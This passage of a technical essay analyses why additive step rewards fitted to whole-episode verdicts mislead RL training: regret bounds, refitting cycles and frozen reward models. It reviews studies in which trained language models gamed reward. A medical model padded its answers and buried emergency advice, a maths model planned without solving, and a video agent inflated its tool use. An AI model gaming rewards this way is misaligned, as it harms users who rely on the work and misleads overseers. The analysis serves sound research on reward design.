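The two-step conjunctive verdict shows that no smaller bound would work in general. When the data policy does each step half the time, the error has magnitude 0.25 on all four episodes, so the bound is 0.5. Suppose deleting has no penalty and making a backup has a penalty slightly above 0.5. The backup's credit is 0.5, so the fitted optimum is to delete without a backup, which is worth 0. Doing both is worth slightly less than 0.5. As the backup's penalty falls towards 0.5, the regret approaches 0.5.

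An error that is the same for every episode in the comparison cancels out too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, in a setting where part of the reward depends only on the prompt. If the model can't represent that part, it can bias a fit to the rewards themselves, but it cancels out in a fit to the differences in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Fitting differences could help when an overseer marks difficult jobs more harshly, but it can't correct a sum that misrepresents how steps combine within one job.

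### When the error is small only on average

A trainer rarely knows the largest error over all possible episodes. What least squares minimises is the average squared error on the data. Let $e$ now be the square root of that average. Suppose that neither $\pi^*$ nor $\hat\pi$ makes any episode more than $C$ times as likely as the data policy $w$ did. For either policy $\pi$,

$$\big|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big|\le\sqrt{\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\big(V(\tau)-\hat V(\tau)\big)^2}\le\sqrt{C\sum_\tau w(\tau)\big(V(\tau)-\hat V(\tau)\big)^2}=e\sqrt C .$$

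The first inequality holds because the size of an average error is never more than the root-mean-square error. The second replaces each $\pi(\tau)$ with its upper bound $C\,w(\tau)$. Replacing $e$ with $e\sqrt C$ in the previous argument gives a regret of at most $2e\sqrt C$.

A large $C$ can make the bound large even when the error $e$ is small. In the cost example, $e$ is 0.09, but $C$ is 100 because the chosen policy always deletes without a backup, which happened in 1% of the data. The bound is 1.8, more than twice the actual regret of 0.7.

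Making the data policy more cautious improves the fit without improving the choice. In the table below, each step still costs 0.3.

| Rate of backing up, rate of deleting | Variance explained | $e$ | Data with deletion only | Fitted total for deletion only, before costs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 99% | 0.0099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
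| 0.999, 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 0.7 |

The error falls towards zero, but $C$ grows so fast that $2e\sqrt C$ rises towards 2. Since the regret stays at 0.7, a better proof could not remove the dependence on $\sqrt C$.

$C$ measures coverage over whole episodes, which is a demanding standard. The theorem by Jia and colleagues uses a less demanding single-step measure but assumes that the verdict is additive. With the single-step measure, $C$ would be only 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three rows, and $e\sqrt C$ would fall from 0.28 to 0.03, while the actual error for deleting without a backup rises from 0.81 to 0.998.

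Even a better method than the additive fit would sometimes need whole-episode coverage. Ren and Xie construct a family of tasks with $H$ required steps in which the best policy takes no step more than twice as often as the data policy does. For any method that learns from $n$ episodes, some task in the family gives an expected regret of at least $\tfrac14(1-n/2^{H-1})$. With 20 steps and 100,000 episodes, the bound is about 0.2.

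### Why low training error need not mean low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this mismatch for learned rewards in general. In their setting, the true reward depends on the state and the action. They measure a learned reward's error as its average absolute difference from the true reward on the data, divided by the true reward's range. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error $\varepsilon$ and regret $L$, if every learned reward with error at most $\varepsilon$ leads only to policies with regret below $L$.

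Their positive result requires the data distribution to give every state-action pair nonzero probability. For any $L$, a small enough $\varepsilon$ then makes the distribution safe, because a small average error limits the error on each pair. If the average error is at most $\varepsilon$, a pair that makes up a fraction $d$ of the data has an error of at most $\varepsilon/d$. The necessary $\varepsilon$ therefore shrinks with the probability of the rarest pair, which is likely to be tiny in a large environment.

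The negative result fixes $\varepsilon$ first. Suppose some policy has regret at least $L$ and visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A learned reward could give these pairs the maximum reward and be correct everywhere else. Its average error would be below $\varepsilon$, yet the bad policy would be optimal for it, because that policy earns the maximum at every step. So the data distribution is unsafe. If an environment has more than $1/\varepsilon$ policies with regret at least $L$ and no pairs in common, at least one of them must visit only pairs that make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, so no data distribution is safe.

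Fluri and colleagues also prove that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy, a common practice with language models.

Their theorems apply to a non-additive verdict if the state includes the full history and the verdict is given as a reward on the last step. But the positive result may then be of little use, because the error of an additive fit may never get as low as the result requires. With the fifty-fifty data policy, the average error in the backup example stays at 0.25 no matter how many episodes the regression uses.

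The negative result shows only that some reward close to the truth leads to a bad policy. That reward need not be a sum over steps, and least squares need not select it. With the increasingly cautious data policies in the table, however, least squares does select a reward that has a tiny average error but leads to large regret.

### Staying close to the data

Neither a high correlation with the true reward nor a low error guarantees that the fitted reward will favour the best policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy, but getting a worse true result than the base policy did. The cost example fits this definition. With the costs subtracted, the correlation between the fitted and true values is 0.90 on the data. The data policy has a true value of −0.21 on average, while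 the policy that maximises the fitted reward has a true value of −0.3.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. If each whole episode counts as a single action, the quantity to maximise is

$$\hat V(\pi)-\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_\tau \frac{\pi(\tau)^2}{w(\tau)}-1}\,,$$

where $\hat V(\pi)$ now includes the costs, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fitted reward on the data and $r$ is its correlation with the true one. The last factor grows quickly when the new policy favours episodes that are rare in the data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if this quantity rises above the base policy's average fitted reward, the true reward has improved as well.

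In the cost example, the penalty is 0.81 for always deleting without a backup and 0.26 for always doing both steps. After the penalty, the first policy scores −0.30 and the second 0.05, so they are now ranked correctly. A policy that randomises can score slightly higher on the penalised reward by doing both steps in 83% of episodes and deleting without a backup in the rest. This mixture is worth 0.28 to the owner, which is well above the data policy but below the 0.4 available.

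Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments with hand-designed or learned rewards, none of which was an additive fit to verdicts. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training on the flawed reward without a penalty gave −599 thousand. Penalising differences from the base policy in the states and actions the agent reached gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. Penalising only differences in the agent's choice of actions in each state gave −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy.

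When a verdict depends on how steps combine, even a penalty on the frequency of each step may miss the change that matters. The two coin-flipping assistants from the discussion of gambles use each command at the same rate, so such a penalty treats them the same, even though only one ever succeeds.

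## Does refitting as the policy changes cure the problem?

An additive fit depends on the policy that produced its data, so an obvious remedy is to refit the step rewards whenever the policy changes. Under certain conditions, a freshly fitted reward gives exactly the right direction for a small change in the policy, even if the verdict isn't a sum of step rewards. But it can be badly wrong about large changes, and an agent that makes a large change after every refit can alternate between two bad policies forever.

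### Credit as a derivative

Consider a policy that does each step $i$ independently with probability $p_i$, and let $J$ be its average verdict. Splitting the average by whether the agent does step $i$ gives

$$J=p_i\,E[V\mid x_i=1]+(1-p_i)\,E[V\mid x_i=0].$$

The two conditional averages don't depend on $p_i$, because the other steps are independent of step $i$. Differentiating therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_i}=E[V\mid x_i=1]-E[V\mid x_i=0]=r_i ,$$

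which is the least-squares credit. If the agent becomes slightly more likely to do step $i$, the average fitted total changes at the same rate as the average verdict. The derivation assumes nothing about the verdict, so it holds for conjunctions, for the invoice that must be paid exactly once, and for any other rule. A known cost can be subtracted from both sides.

In geometric terms, the fitted reward is the tangent plane to the average verdict at the data policy. For another policy with independent steps and probabilities $p'_i$, the average fitted total is

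$$\hat J(p')=J(p)+\sum_i r_i\,(p'_i-p_i).$$

For the backup job, where $J=p_1p_2$, the error of this approximation is

$$J(p')-\hat J(p')=(p'_1-p_1)(p'_2-p_2).$$

The cautious policy backs up 90% of the time and deletes 10% of the time. Raising both probabilities by 0.05 gives an error of only 0.0025. Switching entirely to deleting without a backup gives an error of −0.81, the overestimate found earlier.

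### The general result and its conditions

The same result holds for many policies whose steps aren't independent. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of episode $\tau$. Peters and Schaal (2008), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills with policy gradients*, start from the standard identity

$$\nabla_\theta J=E\big[\psi(\tau)\,V(\tau)\big],\qquad \psi(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

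where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the chosen action. The environment's own probabilities drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. So $\psi$ is a sum of one term per step, even if the verdict isn't.

Now fit a total $\hat V$ by least squares, using step rewards that can represent every component of $\psi$. The prediction error $V-\hat V$ then has an average product of zero with $\psi$, since otherwise a small adjustment would improve the fit. Replacing $V$ with $\hat V$ therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

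$$\nabla_\theta J=E\big[\psi(\tau)\,\hat V(\tau)\big].$$

This is an episode-level version of a well-known theorem about compatible function approximation, proved by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They fit the long-run value of each action in each state, rather than a verdict on the whole episode. Their theorem has two conditions:

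- The derivative of the fitted function with respect to its own weights must equal $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. A function with this property is called compatible with the policy.
- The fit must have reached a local least-squares optimum, with states and actions weighted by how often the current policy produces them.

In a footnote, they mention Tsitsiklis's suggestion that a function may have to be linear in these features to satisfy the first condition. The features also depend on the policy's current parameters, as *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (2024) notes, so they generally change with the policy.

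Sutton and colleagues also prove that if the policy takes a step along the gradient after each fit, repeating the process drives the gradient to zero. The proof requires that the rewards and the policy's second derivatives be bounded, and that the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. This guarantees at best a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

Peters and Schaal's episodic natural actor-critic comes closest to an additive fit of verdicts. Without discounting, it solves one equation per episode:

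$$\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)^{\top}w+J_0=V(\tau).$$

The unknowns are the weights $w$ and a constant $J_0$. Peters and Schaal have a sum of step rewards on the right, but the regression uses only the total. They assume that the episodes come from the current policy, that all episodes start in the same state (or that the values of the starting states average zero), and that the value after the episode ends is zero. The solution $w$ is the natural gradient, a version of the gradient that measures the size of a policy change by its effect on the distribution of episodes. If the parameters are the log-odds of independent steps, the features are $x_i-p_i$ and $w_i$ equals the credit $r_i$.

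This method has worked on a real robot. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Applying the Episodic Natural Actor-Critic Architecture to Motor Primitive Learning*, trained a robot arm with seven joints to hit a baseball as far as possible. The arm couldn't reproduce the stroke after a demonstration, but it hit the ball properly after roughly 200 to 300 trials. How far a ball flies is probably not a sum of contributions from separate moments of the swing, so this is a useful example of an additive regression guiding small changes.

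The regression has one more unknown than the policy has parameters. To get a unique solution, a policy with ten parameters therefore needs at least eleven episodes per update, which is practical for a robot arm. A language model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion episodes per update.

### When even a small step goes wrong

Ordinary return decomposition doesn't use these features. A table with a separate reward for every state-action pair can still represent them if the step description includes everything the policy uses to choose actions. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) states a similar limit for policies that treat groups of states alike. A compatible fit gives the exact gradient for changes that stay within that class.

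The assistant that files receipts violates this condition, because it decides whether to file by checking its payments, and the step description for filing doesn't include them. The correct gradient for filing more often is zero, but every refit on data from that policy gives filing the same credit of 0.8. If the step description also included whether there had been exactly one payment, the fit could reproduce the verdict and filing would get no credit.

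Penalties in the regression, such as the ridge penalty and the smoothing in randomized return decomposition, can also break the equality because they allow the prediction error to be correlated with the features. The equality also assumes unlimited data. With few episodes, even a correct method gives a noisy direction.

### Small steps and jumps in the backup job

In the backup job with a penalty of 0.3 per step, training starts from the cautious policy. The true value of a policy is $p_1p_2-0.3p_1-0.3p_2$, so its derivatives are $p_2-0.3$ for backing up and $p_1-0.3$ for deleting. These equal the freshly fitted credits minus the penalties.

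At the start, the derivatives are −0.2 for backing up and +0.6 for deleting. If the agent changes each probability in small updates proportional to its derivative and refits after every update, its rate of backing up falls from 90% to about 87% by the time it deletes in 30% of episodes. From then on, both derivatives are positive, and the agent ends up always backing up and always deleting. Its true value rises from −0.21 to 0.4, the best available.

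Jumping to the best policy under each new fit gives a very different result. In this example, the agent has a 10% chance at each step of doing the opposite of what its policy chooses, so the data always contain some variety.

| Round | Rate of backing up, rate of deleting | Credit of backing up | Credit of deleting | Best policy under the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Delete only |
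| 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Back up only |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Delete only |

The two policies alternate forever. Each is worth −0.3 without exploration. The agent never chooses to do both steps, although 9% of the episodes in every round contain both. When it mostly backs up, the fit shows that deleting is valuable and backing up is not worth doing. The agent then stops backing up, even though the backups had made deleting valuable.

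More exploration can end the cycle. If the agent does the opposite of what its policy chooses slightly more than 30% of the time or more, but less than half, both credits exceed 0.3 and the policy next jumps to doing both steps. But that much exploration sacrifices a lot of reward, and it is unsafe to collect data by having an assistant delete files at random.

This kind of instability is an old problem in reinforcement learning. Sutton and colleagues point out that a tiny change in an action's estimated value can decide whether an agent selects it. As a result, several standard methods can fail to settle on any policy, even if they find the best possible fit before each policy change. Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2003), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Paradigms for Motor Control*, describe this instability as a loop in which small errors in the values cause large changes in the policy,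 which cause large changes in the values.

Small steps avoid the cycle but can still lead to a poor result. If the cautious assistant had started by backing up in 40% of episodes and deleting in 10%, small steps would have led it to do nothing, which is worth 0. The same happens whenever the two starting probabilities add up to less than 0.6. In the ten-step job with a penalty of 0.01 per step, small steps also lead to doing nothing unless the agent starts by completing each step at least about 60% of the time. The fitted direction is correct in both cases, but the better policy is too far away for a small change to reveal it.

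### Small steps and jumps when order matters

In the A-then-B task, suppose the agent knows neither the slot nor its own earlier choice, so it picks A with the same probability $p$ in both slots. Its average verdict is $p(1-p)$, whose derivative is $1-2p$. The fitted reward for A exceeds that for B by $\tfrac12-p$ in each slot, so the fitted total has the same derivative. With small policy steps and refitting, $p$ settles at 0.5, where the average verdict is 0.25, the highest such an agent can achieve.

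If the agent jumps to the best policy under each new fit, it alternates between AA and BB, because each fit favours the action that was rarer in the data. Both policies are worth 0, apart from occasional successes through exploration.

There is no sharp boundary between a small step and a jump. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) shows that, for a common type of policy, a natural-gradient update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its fitted score and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If $\beta$ is the step size, the log-odds of choosing A change by

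$$\beta\,(r_A-r_B)=\beta\left(\tfrac12-p\right).$$

The policy converges to $p=0.5$ for any step size below 8. At a step size of about 9.2, it can alternate between $p=0.8$ and $p=0.2$ forever. As the step size grows further, each update approaches a full jump to AA or BB.

Giving the slot number to the agent but not to the reward function doesn't help. The reward still pushes both slots in the same direction, so an agent that starts with equal probabilities keeps them equal and again ends with an average verdict of 0.25. At $p=0.8$, choosing A more often in the first slot would raise the average verdict at a rate of 0.2, but the fitted reward gives a rate of −0.3. The step description must contain everything the policy uses, and here it lacks the slot number. If the reward function also receives the slot number, small policy updates lead the agent to choose AB every time and earn 1.

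### Frozen reward models

Many developers fit a reward model once and then train against it for a long time. In the cost example, this helps at first and then hurts. If the cautious assistant trains against the frozen reward fitted to its own data, and each probability changes in proportion to the original credit minus the cost, the rate of deleting rises three times as fast as the rate of backing up falls.

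| Rate of backing up, rate of deleting | Average fitted reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.6, 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 0, 1.0 | 0.51 | −0.30 |

The true value rises at first because the frozen reward initially pushes the assistant in the right direction. Once the assistant deletes in every episode, the reward keeps pushing it to back up less, and the true value falls below its starting point. The fitted reward rises throughout training, so a trainer who watches only that number would see nothing wrong. Having the real overseer score a few new episodes would reveal the decline.

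A single refit could prevent it. Fresh data collected just before the assistant reaches the middle row of the table would give a credit of nearly 1 to backing up and slightly more than 0.6 to deleting. Both credits exceed the cost, so the assistant would go on to do both steps. How long a frozen reward remains useful therefore depends on how far the policy has moved since the fit, not on how many training updates have passed.

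### Replay buffers

A replay buffer stores past episodes for the agent to reuse during training. This reduces the need for new data, but refitting on a buffer doesn't meet the condition that all episodes come from the current policy.

For example, suppose the invoice assistant makes the card payment in half of episodes under both its old and current policies, independently of the transfer. Half of the episodes in its buffer come from the old policy, which made the transfer 10% of the time, and half from the current policy, which makes it 70% of the time. The average transfer rate is therefore 40%, and the fit gives the card payment a credit of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = +0.2. The correct credit for the current policy is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4, so even a small policy step on the just-refitted reward increases double payments.

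Keeping old data can also help. If the backup assistant's buffer holds equal amounts of data from the two policies in its cycle, the fit gives each step a credit of 0.5. Both credits exceed the penalty for taking the step, so the policy switches to doing both steps and the cycle ends. But if the buffer is still 95% cautious data and 5% data from the policy that mostly deletes, backing up gets a credit of about 0.29, slightly less than its penalty. In the A-then-B task, an equal mixture of the two phases gives A and B the same reward, so the agent still has no reason to choose AB.

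Peters and colleagues deal with old data by shrinking the stored statistics after every policy update, using a forgetting factor that ranges from 1 (keep everything) to 0 (discard everything). They guarantee convergence to the true natural gradient only when everything is discarded and the features used to estimate state values are suitable. Discarding everything means collecting a new batch of episodes and verdicts for each update, which is practical when a program gives the verdicts but much less so when a person does.

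### What published methods do

Published return-decomposition methods, including those of Efroni and colleagues and of Gangwani and colleagues, generally refit during training, but on a mixture of old and new episodes. In each round of randomized return decomposition, the algorithm of Ren and colleagues collects an episode with the current policy, adds it to a replay buffer, and updates the reward model with gradient steps on episodes drawn from the whole buffer. It then trains the policy on the updated model's rewards. The reward model therefore keeps changing during training, but it isn't fitted to the current policy alone. Ren and colleagues consider being able to reuse old data an advantage over RUDDER, which they say needs episodes from the current policy.

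Reusing buffered episodes does little harm when the verdict is a sum of step rewards, as it was in the tests. The good results therefore don't show whether refitting on a buffer can keep up when the verdict is non-additive and a step's credit changes with the policy.

### Frozen and refitted prices in a language agent

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and refitted rewards in language-model agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. After each attempt, the agent lists its own errors, giving each one's type, the step where it happened and a quotation from that step. A program checks that the quotation appears in the step. A regression then estimates how the frequency of each error type relates to success across several attempts at the same task. Error types associated with failure get a penalty, which applies to the steps where they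 occurred.

This method is related to the additive fit but isn't a standard example of it, because its regression adds up the effects of the different error types and then uses the sum in a logistic model of which attempts succeed. Training runs for 160 updates. From update 30 onwards, the full method recalculates the coefficients every ten updates, using attempts from the last 50 updates, and blends 30% of each new coefficient with 70% of the old one. The comparison run keeps the coefficients calculated before reinforcement learning began.

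The fitted penalties changed a great deal. In the run with frozen penalties, Zhu and colleagues kept calculating what refitted penalties would have been. Their rank correlation with the original penalties fell from 0.63 at update 30 to −0.07 at update 160. One type of error, forgetting which places the agent had already searched, started with a penalty of zero but had the largest penalty at the first refit. By the end of the run with refitting, types that had started at zero made up 68% of the total penalty. Some of this change comes from scaling the initial penalties differently, and some may come from changes in how the agent diagnoses its errors.

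The agent completed 91.0% of 134 unseen tasks with refitted step rewards and 89.6% with frozen ones, a difference of about two tasks. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the run with frozen rewards also lacked a cap on penalties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of refitting.

Outdated penalties probably could do only limited harm in this experiment, because the agent still received a reward for the actual outcome of each task and the method reduces the penalties to zero by the last update. An agent trained only on fitted step rewards has no outcome reward to correct it when those step rewards are wrong.

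## What happened when trained models were paid for partial progress?

Several research groups have trained language models on rewards that add up credit for the parts of a task. In most of these experiments, people set the credit for each part by hand, or a second language model scored the parts. Few researchers fitted the credit to verdicts on whole episodes. The results show how models respond to credit for parts, but not whether fitting it to those verdicts would have produced the same credit.

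Step rewards written by hand can differ a lot from those fitted to verdicts. Suppose an answer must meet two requirements, and the model independently meets the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Someone writing the reward by hand might give 0.5 for each. An additive fit to all-or-nothing verdicts would give 0.02 for the easy requirement and 0.9 for the hard one, because meeting one changes the verdict only when the model also meets the other.

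### Step rewards fitted to outcomes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to return decomposition, in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to hold three kinds of conversation with a simulated user: tutoring a student who reveals a maths problem piece by piece, drafting a document, and diagnosing a patient. The model receives a score $R$ between 0 and 1 only when the conversation ends.

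Their reward model gives a number to every token (a word or part of a word) that the assistant writes:

$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\text{token}\mid\text{conversation so far})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token}\mid\text{conversation so far})}.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is a language model that changes during training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed one, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A token has a positive reward if $\pi_\phi$ assigns it a higher probability than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The token rewards are summed over the conversation, a logistic function turns the total into a prediction of $R$, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ to improve that prediction. The fit is additive apart from the logistic function, and Wang and colleagues keep refitting it on new conversations as the policy changes.

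An earlier method, PRIME, trains the policy on individual token rewards. Wang and colleagues instead add up the token rewards within each turn of the conversation. They also tested a rescaled version, which converts the turn rewards into shares that add up to 1 and multiplies each share by the conversation's actual score. The rescaled rewards therefore add up to that score, and every turn in a conversation that scores 0 gets a reward of 0.

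The table gives results for one of the three learning algorithms they tried, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt.

| Reward given to the policy | Maths accuracy (%) | Match with target document (BLEU) | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, given to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Final score, split at random between turns | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Fitted, per token (PRIME) | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
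| Fitted, per turn | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Fitted, per turn, rescaled to the final score | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The fitted turn rewards helped with documents and diagnosis but made no difference to maths accuracy until Wang and colleagues rescaled them. They report a 34.4% improvement in maths with the rescaled rewards, but on a score that also penalises long answers. Accuracy alone rose by about 12%.

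Token rewards did worse than the plain final score on diagnosis under all three learning algorithms. On ordinary maths problems they seem to make little difference. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) lists a published model trained with PRIME that averaged 48.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for one trained on final answers alone. The two models used different training recipes, so a gap that small doesn't show much.

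The fitted totals were only moderately accurate. Among conversations that began with the same prompt, their rank correlation with the real scores settled between 0.5 and 0.75. If no two conversations tie, this means the fit puts between an eighth and a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order. The way the fit divided credit among the turns of a conversation looked sensible, though. Three human experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and the fitted turn rewards agreed with 47 of the 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

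This was a favourable test for an additive fit because the reward for each token depends on the whole conversation up to that point, so the same sentence can receive different rewards in different conversations. The worst errors in the backup and key-and-treasure examples came from step descriptions that left out the history. Wang and colleagues also refitted the reward throughout training, but its scale still drifted. On a fixed set of conversations, the relation between the fitted total and the real score changed from one update to the next, although the ranking of the turns settled quickly. The rescaled version removes that drift, which probably explains why it helped most with the learning algorithm that has to predict future rewards.

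### Collecting the easy parts

When people or judges set the credit instead, models often learned to earn whatever credit was easiest to get. The clearest example is the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A language model judged each answer against roughly 30 criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

The researchers then scored the trained models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on a health benchmark's own criteria for each question, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising doctors wrote and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the coverage of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In an 8-billion-parameter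 version, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 updates.

The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

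A language model also judged appropriateness. Its agreement with doctors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. A judge from the same family as the one used in training recorded a much smaller fall, from 78.0 to 69.8, so the direction of the change seems reliable but its size depends on the judge. The main judge and a model from another family also compared pairs of answers without seeing any criteria. After ties and inconsistent decisions were excluded, the main judge chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and the second judge chose it in 94%.

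Cheng and colleagues saw a similar failure in maths. They trained a reward model on a large dataset of solutions whose individual steps people had marked right or wrong, then used it to score each step of new solutions. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one example, the model being trained spent three steps planning its approach and then made mistakes in the algebra. The planning scored well and the algebra badly, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

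In video editing, the easy thing to collect was careful-looking work. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make film trailers. Its tasks were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. One judge model scored every turn and a different one helped score the finished edit. For an action at turn $t$ of attempt $i$, the training signal was

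$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}},$$

where the first term compares the finished edit with other attempts at the same task, the second compares the turn's score with the scores of those attempts at the same turn, and $\lambda$ was 0.5.

After about update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the scores of the finished edits fell. The agent inspected more footage, made 166 tool calls per attempt and ran out of its budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 52 calls and 0.3% when it trained on outcomes alone. It scored 0.334 overall, better than the untrained model's 0.284 but well below the 0.413 from outcome-only training.

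Unlike an ordinary sum of step rewards, this signal applies each turn's score only to the action taken in that turn. It also subtracts the average score at the same turn number, so extra turns don't automatically earn more. The long, unfinished attempts probably arose because the judge gave inspection and reflection high scores at almost any point, and no single turn scored low enough to show that time was running out.

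### Changing how the scores combine

These failures could have causes other than addition, such as badly chosen medical criteria or a trained model that wrote too much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is unusually useful for separating possible causes because it kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed other things one at a time.

They began with a test that required no training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions in specific ways and measured how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the plain sum with two alternatives. The first puts the same criteria, word for word, into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The second is the full method, ProRubric, which also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes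 the whole group fail.

| Edit to the answer | Sum of criteria | Same criteria in groups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

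The last row shows that changes of about one point are within the judge's ordinary variation. Under the sum, mentioning something relevant therefore clearly raised the score, while deleting the most important advice barely lowered it. An answer with both edits would score roughly six points higher.

Grouping removed the reward for mentioning things, but it didn't noticeably increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. This is likely because many groups were already failing, so missing one more criterion didn't lower the score.

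The training results for Qwen3-4B follow the same pattern.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, plus one criterion for staying relevant | 34.2 | 33.7 |
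| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading all the criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain why appropriateness fell. Giving the critical criteria more weight and removing the weight on formatting and duplicate criteria didn't help either. Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost.

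The results don't show that a strict all-or-nothing rule is necessary. A judge that read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10 did as well as the full method. So did a version that gave four levels of credit for each group, which reached 36.3. None of these rewards adds up separate scores for every small criterion. Merging all the criteria into one group also gave 36.9 for appropriateness, but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two-thirds of the sets of attempts that the trainer compared, every attempt then received the same reward, which left nothing to learn from those sets.

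The choice of criteria also mattered. Adding one criterion to the sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping. This criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It was weighted heavily, at between a fifth and a half of all the others combined, and it covers much the same qualities as the doctors' criteria. Adding it to the full method raised appropriateness to 43.1.

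Every version in the table still made the model's answers less appropriate than before training. The full method adds up scores across its groups, so extra material can still earn reward. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. When the reward was the plain sum, a strong penalty for departing from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little.

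Adding up criteria lowered scores on a separate set of four general criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, just naming an item usually got no credit, because the criteria required things like a correct derivation. The model's answers there became less appropriate because it added real but unrequested material. The writing rewards also gave credit for extra material, and the researchers don't know why writing still improved.

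Cheng and colleagues tested a different way of combining scores. They replaced the sum with something close to the minimum, on the view that one bad step spoils a solution. If each step scores 0 or 1, the minimum is exactly a conjunctive verdict. In practice they multiply each step's score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the worst step:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i .$$

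As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and all the others get 0. They used $T=0.1$.

Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.6. If each step gets credit for its own score plus all later ones, the credits are 1.8, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.6, so even the wrong third step gets positive credit. If credit is based on the exact minimum instead, the first three steps each get −0.5 and the last gets 0. The steps before the mistake are discouraged because they led to it, and the step after it gets no credit because it doesn't change the minimum.

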